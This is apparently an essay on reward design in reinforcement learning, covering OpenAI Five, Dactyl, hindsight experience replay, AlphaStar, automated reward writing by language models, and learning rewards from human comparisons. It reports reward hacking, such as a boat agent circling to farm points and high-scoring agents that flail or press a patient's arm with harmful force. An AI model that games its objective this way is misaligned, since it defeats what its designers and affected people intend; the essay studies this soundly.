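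Removing the other rewards also removed each hero's individual feedback. All five heroes receive the same reward for a win, so the agent in effect trained with team spirit at 1 from the start, whereas OpenAI's small runs normally used 0.3. The agent may have needed some of the extra experience to learn which hero had contributed to the result.

After watching the games, Berner and colleagues thought the agent played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights later. The more likely cause of the weaker opening is credit assignment, because what the value network learns from game results reaches the opening last. Discounting cannot explain much of it, since the result kept nearly half its weight even at the start of the game.

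Self-play probably made learning from wins and losses possible. When an agent plays a copy of itself, one side wins and the other loses, however badly both play, so even a beginner sees both outcomes and can learn from the difference. By contrast, a robot that has to put a box in a particular place may fail every time.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* states in its main text that the additional signals were "important for successful training", although an agent learned to play without them. Both can be true if success means beating professionals with the computing power OpenAI had. The team never tried the win/loss reward alone at that scale.

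### Creep blocking and the lane penalty

Two of OpenAI's special-purpose rewards were less necessary than the team had expected. OpenAI originally used the first to teach its one-against-one bot creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own side's creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creeps closer to home.

Later, a team member left a two-against-two model training while he was on holiday, to see how much it would improve. When he came back, the model had learned to creep block without any reward for it. Creep blocking helps indirectly, because a hero can collect gold and experience more safely near its own tower. This result was a chance observation in a different version of the game, and OpenAI did not say how much extra training the model had needed. The result suggests that the dedicated reward had saved time on a skill the agent could discover anyway.

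OpenAI Five's heroes were also penalized for leaving an assigned lane. OpenAI introduced this penalty when all five heroes kept moving together along a single lane, and in June 2018 presented it as a new way to make the agents explore. The team later trained agents with and without lane assignments and found little difference in their ratings. Berner and colleagues concluded that the penalty "may not have been necessary in the end".

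The comparison measured skill, so it does not show whether the heroes still clustered without the penalty. The clustering had appeared in an earlier version of the system, and other changes may have fixed it before the test. If so, the penalty could have been useful when OpenAI added it but redundant by the time of the test. Only an experiment like this can show whether a term in the reward function is still needed, and OpenAI published such experiments for only a few parts of its reward.

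### Learning from failed attempts

A year before Dactyl, OpenAI had developed a way to train robots without shaped rewards. A robot that never reaches its target gets the same reward for every attempt, so it has nothing to learn from. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) solved this by pretending afterwards that the place the robot did reach had been the target. They compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

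The method, abbreviated HER, requires a policy that receives the target as an input. It then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts to reach a target g. Its reward is −1 after each step that leaves the target unmet and 0 after each step that meets it.
2. The program stores every step of the attempt in memory, along with g and the reward.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different target g′, such as the final position of the object, and recalculates the rewards for g′.
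4. The learning algorithm trains on a random sample of both kinds of memory.

The paper illustrates this with a string of bits that the agent has to turn into a given target by flipping one bit at a time. If the target is 1111 and two flips turn 0000 into 0110, the agent receives −1 twice. If the program replays the attempt with 0110 as the target, the rewards become −1 and 0, and the agent has an example of success. Over many attempts, it learns how each flip changes the string and can apply this to targets it has never reached.

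With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible strings, and a standard algorithm could still find the target often enough to learn, but it failed with longer strings. With HER, the same algorithm solved the problem for up to 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ strings.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested HER on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The learning algorithm was DDPG, which suits continuous movements. They ran it with and without HER, first with the −1 and 0 reward and then with rewards based on distance:

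r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p.

Here s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2.

| Algorithm | Reward for success only | Distance-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Solved none of the three tasks | Solved none |
| DDPG with HER | Solved all three almost perfectly | Solved none |

Rescaling the distances did not help, nor did adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object. The success-only results involved a little human help on the lifting task, where half the training attempts began from a recorded state in which the arm already held the box. The researchers later found they could drop the recorded state if some of the targets were on the table.

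"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests two reasons why the shaped rewards failed. First, reducing the distance is a different objective from finishing inside the target radius. Second, shaped rewards penalize clumsy movements, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all. With the squared distance (p = 2), for example, knocking the box 5 cm in a random direction raises the squared distance to the target by 25 cm² on average, wherever the target is. An agent that can't yet control the box therefore does better by leaving it alone. Under the success-only reward, a push in the wrong direction gets the same reward as no push.

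With λ = 1 and p = 1, the formula is the old distance minus the new one, the same form as Dactyl's progress term. That term worked well in Dactyl, so the 2017 failure does not show that this kind of reward fails in general. Dactyl's reward also included a bonus for reaching the target. Its block started on the palm, where almost any finger movement would turn it, whereas the robot arm had to find the box first. The projects also used different learning algorithms.

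In a published review of the 2017 paper, a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference asked for a test on a task where shaping was already known to work. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this request in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the same four combinations of algorithm and reward on a wider set of tasks, including turning a block with a simulated Shadow hand, and repeated each run five times. They chose the training settings by searching across all four combinations.

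HER again did best with the success-only reward, but this time it also learned from distance-based rewards. Without HER, DDPG usually learned more easily from the distance-based rewards, although on many of the hand tasks it learned nothing from either kind. Shaping therefore helps an algorithm that would otherwise never succeed, but it can hinder one that can learn from failures.

Plappert and colleagues offer two explanations for why the simpler reward worked better. First, the network that predicts returns only has to distinguish success from failure, instead of reproducing a complicated function of positions and rotations. Second, a distance-based reward favours going straight to the target, even when it may be better to get a proper grip first.

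The same report lists combining HER with algorithms such as PPO as an open problem. PPO learns from the actions of its current policy, whereas HER learns from stored attempts whose goals were changed afterward. This may be one reason Dactyl, which used PPO, had a progress term in its reward. HER also needs a task in which an attempt that misses one goal reaches another. A lost game of Dota 2 has no position that counts as a win, so someone would have to choose intermediate goals, much as OpenAI's team chose events to reward.

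Later researchers have continued to use both success-only and shaped rewards. In *Contact Energy Based Hindsight Experience Prioritization*, Sayar, Bing and colleagues (2023) kept the success-only reward and used touch sensors to pick out the failed attempts with the most contact, which they expected to be the most informative. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation* (2022) examined HER's weaknesses in simulation and on real robots, and proposed alternatives that shape the reward and the goals.

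### Human replays in AlphaStar

DeepMind faced the same difficulty in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player makes thousands of decisions over about ten minutes. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind reported that its agent had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the main reward in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting, so nobody had to decide what a building or a unit was worth.

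The guidance came from human players instead. AlphaStar first learned to imitate them from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. It also received pseudo-rewards, extra rewards for following a strategy drawn at random from the recordings. One measured how closely its first 20 buildings and units matched the human player's, and another compared what the agent and the player had built and used over the whole game. Each type was active with a probability of 25%, so the agent also spent much of its training without them.

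Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in a simplified setting with one map and one pair of opposing factions. The ratings are in Elo, where a 140-point lead means winning about 69% of the time.

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
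| The same, with human strategies and pseudo-rewards | 1,540 |

The agent with no human data learned only from wins and losses, and it finished below the game's own "very easy" bot, which was rated 418. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft worthwhile. Self-play always produces a winner, even if neither side tries a better strategy.

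Most of the improvement came from imitation and the penalty. The last step added 140 points, but this gain was not due to the pseudo-rewards alone, because the agent also received the human strategy as an input. AlphaStar used a large archive of expert play instead of a hand-weighted list of events, while OpenAI Five used almost no human game data. DeepMind did not test AlphaStar with a hand-written reward instead, so the results do not show which approach would have been more efficient.

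### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues kept a list of rewarded events but let a computer choose the weight of each one. Their agents played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes won.

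The researchers listed 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent (which sends the opponent back to base). They decided whether each event was good or bad, but the size of its reward started at random. They trained 30 agents in parallel. From time to time the program compared two of them, and if one was losing too often, it copied the stronger agent's network and reward weights. Small random changes to the copied weights provided new variations to test. Each agent learned to maximise its own rewards, but winning determined which agents were copied.

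The agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. But OpenAI Five's event weights stayed nearly fixed, and its developers adjusted team spirit and the horizon by hand.

To measure the benefit, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents on the game's standard points, which give 6 for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, and 1 or 2 for smaller achievements. They then tested agents' navigation and cooperation by having them collect flags with no opponents present, a task none of these agents had trained for.

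| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Standard points | 14 |
| Evolved rewards | 23 |
| Evolved rewards and a more elaborate memory | 37 |

The first two agents differed only in their rewards, so the increase from 14 to 23 is evidence that the hand-written weights were limiting the agent's performance. Achieving it required training a population of agents, and people still had to supply the events and their signs.

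Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a Capture the Flag agent on the final result alone, and it learned nothing. The discount on later rewards makes it hard to tell whether this is stronger evidence for shaping than OpenAI's tests. With γ = 0.99 and 15 steps a second, the horizon was under seven seconds. At the start of a five-minute match, the result had a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and ten seconds from the end its weight was still only 0.22. OpenAI lengthened the horizon when it removed the other rewards, and its agent learned. The Capture the Flag agent might have done better with the same change.

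### Speed and final skill

The clearest benefit of shaping in Dota 2 was faster training, which at OpenAI's scale could decide whether a project was feasible. The final OpenAI Five run involved 180 days of training, so a tenfold slowdown would have stretched it to about five years. The tenfold ratio comes from the much simpler one-against-one game, where the win/loss agent also had less hardware. The ratio could be quite different for a professional-level team.

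Neither win/loss experiment shows how good the agent would eventually have become. Both agents finished well below OpenAI's best agents, but they may have needed more training time or been stuck on a weaker style of play. Because the experiments removed all the intermediate rewards together, they also don't show whether the agents needed the whole list or whether a few terms for gold, experience and towers would have given most of the gain in training speed.

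Weak evidence suggests that the shaped reward limited the finished agent. When the team set the 128 leftover team-spirit parameters to zero, the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training missed the improvement because the shaped reward did not reflect it. A reward for winning alone would at least have increased. OpenAI could have tested whether the shaped reward was a limit by training an agent on it until the agent was skilled and then rewarding only wins and losses, but it published no such run.

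## How much work the rewards took and how they went wrong

OpenAI's team wrote the Dota 2 reward function once, at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues report that they made minor tweaks when new versions of the game came out, and that their initial choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". Taken alone, this suggests that a hand-written reward can take little work even for a very complicated task.

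### Adjustments after the first version

Other parts of the same paper suggest the work went on longer. Berner and colleagues give "reward structure" as an example of what they changed as they learned from experiments. They list 15 major changes made during the final run, none of them to the reward, but they leave out minor ones, including "improvements to partial reward weights". OpenAI did not publish the number or size of these improvements.

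The researchers also kept adjusting team spirit and the horizon by hand, two settings that help define what the agent is trained to maximise. They did not have enough computing power to test each change in a separate run, so they tried changes on the main agent and reversed the ones that failed.

In the last few days before The International in August 2018, the OpenAI Five team kept changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network, hoping for a surprise improvement. OpenAI Five lost both its games. The team later called such frantic searching "designing skyscrapers" and concluded that people choose settings poorly when they rely on intuition under time pressure.

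The two accounts are consistent if the list of rewarded events stayed nearly fixed while the weights and schedules changed. The remark about working fairly well refers to the choice of "what to reward", which is the list, but it includes no comparison with other lists. Rerun took two months to train, so trying several complete reward functions at full scale would have taken a great deal of compute, and a better one may have existed.

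Dota 2 also made the reward easier to write. Players already track gold, kills and towers to judge who is ahead, and the game's programming interface gives exact values for them. Dactyl's designers had a similar advantage in their simulator, and they could reuse their three reward terms for the Rubik's cube.

### A penalty for reaching level 25

A mistake in the reward could go unnoticed for some time. In June 2018, OpenAI disclosed a bug in the code that had beaten amateur players. The bug gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game, even though gaining levels makes a hero stronger.

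That month's agents won two of their first three games against an amateur team ranked around the 93rd percentile of players, and did the same against a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile. OpenAI commented that it was possible "to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs".

Several features of the training probably limited the damage. Heroes usually reach level 25 only late in a long game, and at γ = 0.9997 a penalty 20 minutes away keeps about 7% of its weight. Subtracting the enemy team's average also cancels the penalty if all ten heroes reach level 25 at about the same time. A team could also avoid the penalty by doing what the designers wanted and winning before any hero reached level 25.

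OpenAI fixed this bug along with several others, including rare crashes during training, and compared the old code only with the version containing all the fixes. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the faulty penalty reduced the agent's skill.

### 128 parameters and the gap between reward and winning

A team member found a subtler problem by accident while debugging a failed change to the network. It involved the 128 parameters left over from the experiment with random team spirit. Their values no longer depended on anything in the game, so they only added a constant to the next layer's input, and the team had left them in place as harmless. Setting them to zero raised the win rate to about 55%, with little change in the shaped reward. Random changes in other directions always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues do not know why setting the parameters to zero helped.

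PPO optimizes the shaped reward, which this change would not have increased. The extra five percentage points therefore measure a gap between the reward and its purpose.

The shaped reward did not rise, which may seem odd because winning is one of the events it counts. A win is worth 5 and a loss −5, so a 55% win rate is worth an average of 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 per hero before discounting, compared with 0 at 50%.

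One explanation is that the new version earned about 0.5 less from gold, towers and the other events, in which case those rewards were working against winning. Another is that the total rose, but too little to notice. A hero that earns 20,000 gold in a game collects a raw score of 120 from gold alone, so a difference of 0.5 could easily be lost in ordinary variation. In that case, the reward increased with winning, but by too little to guide training.

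The gap was small, since a 55% win rate corresponds to about 1.2 points of TrueSkill. But it came from a single change, found by chance, in a network of about 159 million parameters. Training with the shaped reward therefore missed at least this much skill, and possibly more.

### Are goals brittle?

The agent trained on 180 years of games a day with a serious error in its reward function, the level-25 bug, and still played well. This looks like evidence against the argument, made by some people who worry about advanced AI, that a powerful optimiser amplifies a small mistake in its goal until its behaviour is far from what the designers wanted. One case cannot settle the matter. A better test would be to distort a reward function deliberately, by larger and larger amounts, until the agent's behaviour breaks down.

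The bug is a poor guide to other tasks, because most have no opponent to punish mistakes. Dota 2 is a zero-sum game with a clear winner, so an agent that neglects winning soon loses reward. If a team stopped collecting experience to stay below level 25, its opponents would grow stronger, kill its heroes and destroy its towers, all of which would reduce its reward.

The designers also checked the agent against the true goal throughout training by measuring its TrueSkill rating, which depends only on who wins. When the rating fell after they gave the agent a new ability, they withdrew the ability and introduced it more slowly. They also arranged games against employees, amateurs and professionals. As early as March 2017, such games had revealed that the one-against-one agent, which could beat other bots, "got confused against humans". The team responded by randomising heroes' health, speed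 and other properties in training, and the agent began to beat people. OpenAI Five's success is therefore stronger evidence about flawed rewards under close supervision than about flawed rewards that nobody checks.

Random errors in a reward tend to cancel out over many games, but an agent can exploit a consistent error. The level-25 penalty was consistent, but a hero could gain only by avoiding it. A mistaken bonus for something a hero could do repeatedly would have been much more dangerous.

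### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI had already seen such a bonus go wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

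The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) interprets the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, much like the reward in the bicycle experiment. The boat's reward was arguably worse than a flawed shaping reward, because OpenAI describes no separate reward for finishing the race. OpenAI Five's reward function at least included a reward for winning.

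Dota 2 also has reappearing targets, the waves of creeps that heroes kill for gold. But a team that only killed creeps would eventually lose its base to the enemy, whereas nothing stopped the boat from circling. This supports the explanation that competition protected OpenAI Five from some of the flaws in its reward. The boat also shows that a reward can fail even when nobody at the laboratory wrote it, since the faulty rule came from the game's designers.

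OpenAI suggested several remedies, including imitating human players and having people evaluate the agent's behaviour. It thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

### Shaping rewards for a simulated hand

In robotics, researchers more often complain about the labour of writing rewards. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints to carry a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door, and turn a pen to a requested orientation.

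When the only reward was for completing the task, the hand never succeeded at the ball, nail or door tasks by random exploration, so it learned nothing on them. With shaped rewards, one of the two algorithms tested learned all four tasks, but only after what the paper calls "careful, laborious" work on the rewards. The other, DDPG, failed even after considerable tuning.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then went back to the reward for completion and gave the agent 25 demonstrations of each task. A person recorded these in virtual reality for every task except the pen. The agent first learned to copy the demonstrations, which was usually not enough to succeed. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with an extra incentive, which faded over time, to stay close to the demonstrations. The table gives the hours of simulated robot experience needed to succeed 90% of the time.

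| Task | Shaped reward | Completion reward only | Completion reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a ball | 98 | Never learned | 5.8 |
| Hammering a nail | 50 | Never learned | 6.1 |
| Opening a door | 16 | Never learned | 4.7 |
| Turning a pen | 96 | 322 | 3.3 |

The demonstrations saved a great deal of time but did not entirely replace reward shaping. People found the pen too hard to handle in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so the demonstrations for that task came from another agent, which had trained for a long time on a shaped reward.

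The pen task is the most similar to Dactyl's, and the only one the hand could learn from the completion reward alone. In both tasks, the object starts in the hand, so the task may explain Dactyl's short reward as much as its designers' skill does.

Policies trained on shaped rewards also moved unnaturally, and a policy trained to carry one ball did badly when the ball's size or mass changed. Policies trained with demonstrations coped much better. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the difficulty of turning a person's understanding of a task into a mathematical reward. The reward may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI got Dactyl's policy to handle such variation by randomising the simulation and training for much longer. When Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the ball during training, the shaped reward did not produce a robust policy in the time it had taken to learn with a single ball.

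### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

People usually design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of them described how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight groups had adjusted the weights or terms until the car learned to drive acceptably. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt.

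Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward function in a one-hour session.

The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It became hungry whenever it went a step without eating, and it could not eat while thirsty. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it had to return to the water. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

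The participants could have used a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which was correct and which all the available algorithms could learn from. But 97% of them added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

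One participant's reward shows how this happened:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |

Under this reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and never eat, even though the best state has the highest reward and the worst has the lowest. An agent that stands at the water and drinks constantly collects about 0.3 per step while it starves. The food can be nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. It then has to walk back at −1 per step.

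Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants chose numbers by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up over time. Overlooking this is the same mistake that made the bicycle go in circles, and participants made it here with just four numbers to choose.

Many participants also fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did considerably better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an agent averaged about 28 steps per game without hunger when trained with a discarded reward, but 0.2 when trained with the submitted reward and the same algorithm.

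To see how general this was, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results. They then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order. Many of these functions were combinations that no designer would choose, so the problem may be smaller for sensible rewards.

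This finding makes it more surprising that OpenAI Five kept improving as OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds and left the event weights almost unchanged. But among other differences, the study's participants had an hour and an unfamiliar puzzle, while OpenAI's team knew Dota 2 well and had months to notice mistakes. Booth and colleagues also tested only one task, so their percentages are not error rates for reward design in general.

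Researchers have begun to build tools for catching such errors. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences among different behaviors. The measure can mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

### Rewards written by language models

The survey also found that 89% of practitioners considered their own rewards suboptimal, a figure that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite in their case for automating the work. Their system has a language model, GPT-4, write the reward as computer code and improve it by trial and error. It works as follows:

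1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. The system trains an agent on each candidate that runs and scores the agent with a separate measure of success, which a person has written.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its score, and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training.
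5. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats for a total of five rounds.

GPT-4 gets more information from the record of individual terms than from the score alone. For example, the agent is probably learning nothing from a term that stays constant throughout training. In one example, where the task was to turn an object in the hand, GPT-4 made the reward for correct rotation more sensitive to small errors, changed the formula for the distance from the fingertips to the object, and added a term for spinning too fast.

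Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks and compared its rewards with the ones the tasks' designers wrote. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The 83% appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other).

The group of 20 is the closer comparison with Dactyl, because each task used a pair of simulated Shadow hands, for example passing an object from one to the other. Eureka also trained a single Shadow hand to spin a pen rapidly between its fingers, starting with easier movements and building up to the full trick. Ma and colleagues considered this infeasible with hand-written rewards. The demonstration was in simulation, so it did not involve the problems of a physical hand that took up most of the effort on Dactyl.

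Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human ones using training settings that others had tuned for the human rewards. By Booth and colleagues' findings, this should have put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the selection process favoured Eureka, which chose its reward from up to 400 candidates per task across five searches, using the same measure that later decided the comparison. The human designers may have tried far fewer candidates.

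OpenAI could in principle have used this method for Dota 2, with the win rate as the measure of success. Its small experiments each took about a week and used 64 GPUs to update the network. Running sixteen at a time would have required 1,024 GPUs, fewer than the 1,536 that OpenAI Five used at its peak, and five rounds would have taken about five weeks. But such short runs would have selected rewards that helped an unskilled agent improve, and those might not be the best rewards for a skilled one.

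### Automated reward design in 2026

Many successors to Eureka have appeared since 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, puts 14 methods into a common framework and compares six of them with equal amounts of training. REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The differences among the other methods were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

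The researchers also tested 30 individual features of these systems, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, rather than the last one
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- showing the language model its last four rounds of work

Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The study suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Much of automated reward design thus seems to be the same kind of tuning that human designers do.

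Eureka still needs a person to write the measure of success. RDA, a 2026 method, replaces this measure with a model that uses images of the agent's behaviour to estimate how fully it has completed the task. With a few simple features added, RDA outperformed every earlier method except REvolve without using the official score. An otherwise identical version that did use the score came first overall.

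High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether they had done the task as a person would expect. On the tasks of making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the available score, but they flailed wildly, and both raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether the score itself was at fault, the researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well.

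In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are too few to measure how common such behaviour is, but the backward-hopping programs show directly that the human-written score was faulty. If a language model searches for rewards that maximise that score, the rewards it finds will have the same fault. The researchers expect better search to make the problem worse unless the score also reflects how the task should be done.

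The difficulty remains when success is judged from images, because a camera cannot show how hard a robot is pressing. Human raters' judgements of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the official scores on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks.

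## Learning the reward from human comparisons instead

People can often tell good behaviour from bad without being able to write a formula for the difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent, asked which clip was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. This network, called a reward model, supplied the agent's reward in place of a hand-written function.

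### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the reward that the model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the agent starts using its updated predictions.

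The model assigns a reward to every step. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.13 if the model gave the chosen clip 88%. If it gave that clip only 12%, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the model much more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

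The predicted preference between two clips depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Because the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the prediction. The researchers therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent used them.

They tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 human answers per task were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports superhuman play in the driving game Enduro but failure in Q*bert and Breakout.

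Robotics agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, which a program had answered using the true reward, did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this happened because the learned reward favoured any behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which is a form of shaping. People also shaped the reward deliberately. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and this helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

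### Two ways to teach a backflip

The method's best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) compares it with a backflip trained on a reward function that OpenAI wrote by hand.

| | Learned reward | Written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Less than an hour | Two hours |
| What people provided | About 900 comparisons | A one-line formula |
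| Result | Repeated backflips, landing upright | Backflips that OpenAI calls "a lot less elegant" |

The agent with the learned reward practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which took much less real time. The written reward was

backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint drive + 0.05 × backward speed),

where joint drive is large when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. Because the formula multiplies everything by the spin, height earns nothing unless the robot is also rotating. It has no term for landing well or for how the flip looks, whereas a person comparing clips can take both into account.

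This is a single comparison, and OpenAI itself judged which flip was more elegant. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the result does not show how well untrained people would have done. The hour also excludes building the system that learned from the answers, although that system could be reused for other tasks. With the same settings, the researchers taught another simulated robot to run on one leg using 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars using about 1,300.

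### Which came first

Christiano submitted the first version of the paper on 12 June 2017. OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot beat Dendi two months later. OpenAI announced OpenAI Five in June 2018, and Dactyl also appeared that year, so neither could have prompted the method. Work on the one-against-one bot had begun by March 2017, but Christiano and colleagues motivate their method with other examples, such as a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. OpenAI had already helped develop a way to learn rewards from people when it trained OpenAI Five and Dactyl, but it still wrote both rewards by hand.

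Some people had links to both lines of work. Alex Ray, who co-wrote OpenAI's post about the backflip, also co-wrote *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Two later OpenAI papers applied learned rewards to language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) thank Shariq Hashme for help with data collection in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) thank Christopher Berner and Chris Hesse for help with computing in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. All three names are on the OpenAI Five paper. But neither language paper bases its case for learned rewards on Dota 2 or Dactyl, and Berner and colleagues were fairly satisfied with the reward they had written. These papers don't support the idea that the two projects taught OpenAI to learn rewards from people.

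OpenAI Five and Dactyl can still serve as evidence, whatever OpenAI concluded from them at the time. Researchers give three arguments for learning a reward: writing one takes too much work, hand-written rewards go wrong, and some goals are impossible to write down.

### How much work comparisons save

The backflip example supports the argument that comparisons can take less work than writing a reward function by hand. Comparisons can also be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for the same run cost about $25.

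Learning from comparisons would have saved less work in Dota 2 and Dactyl, because OpenAI's team chose the Dota events once and adjusted them later, and Dactyl's reward had only three terms. Comparisons might also have worked badly for Dota 2. A two-second clip shows very little of a 45-minute game, and a judge would have to know the game well to tell whether a hero was right to retreat. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their agent failed at Q*bert, a far simpler game, because the short clips were confusing. Longer clips would give more context but take longer to judge.

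Dactyl's simulator already measured exactly how far the block had turned towards its target. A person comparing two clips could have judged by eye which block had turned further, but less precisely and far more slowly.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, describe comparisons as an inefficient way for people to communicate, since an hour of comparisons provides only a few hundred bits of information. They had an expert play each game first and trained the agent to imitate the recordings before it learned from comparisons. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

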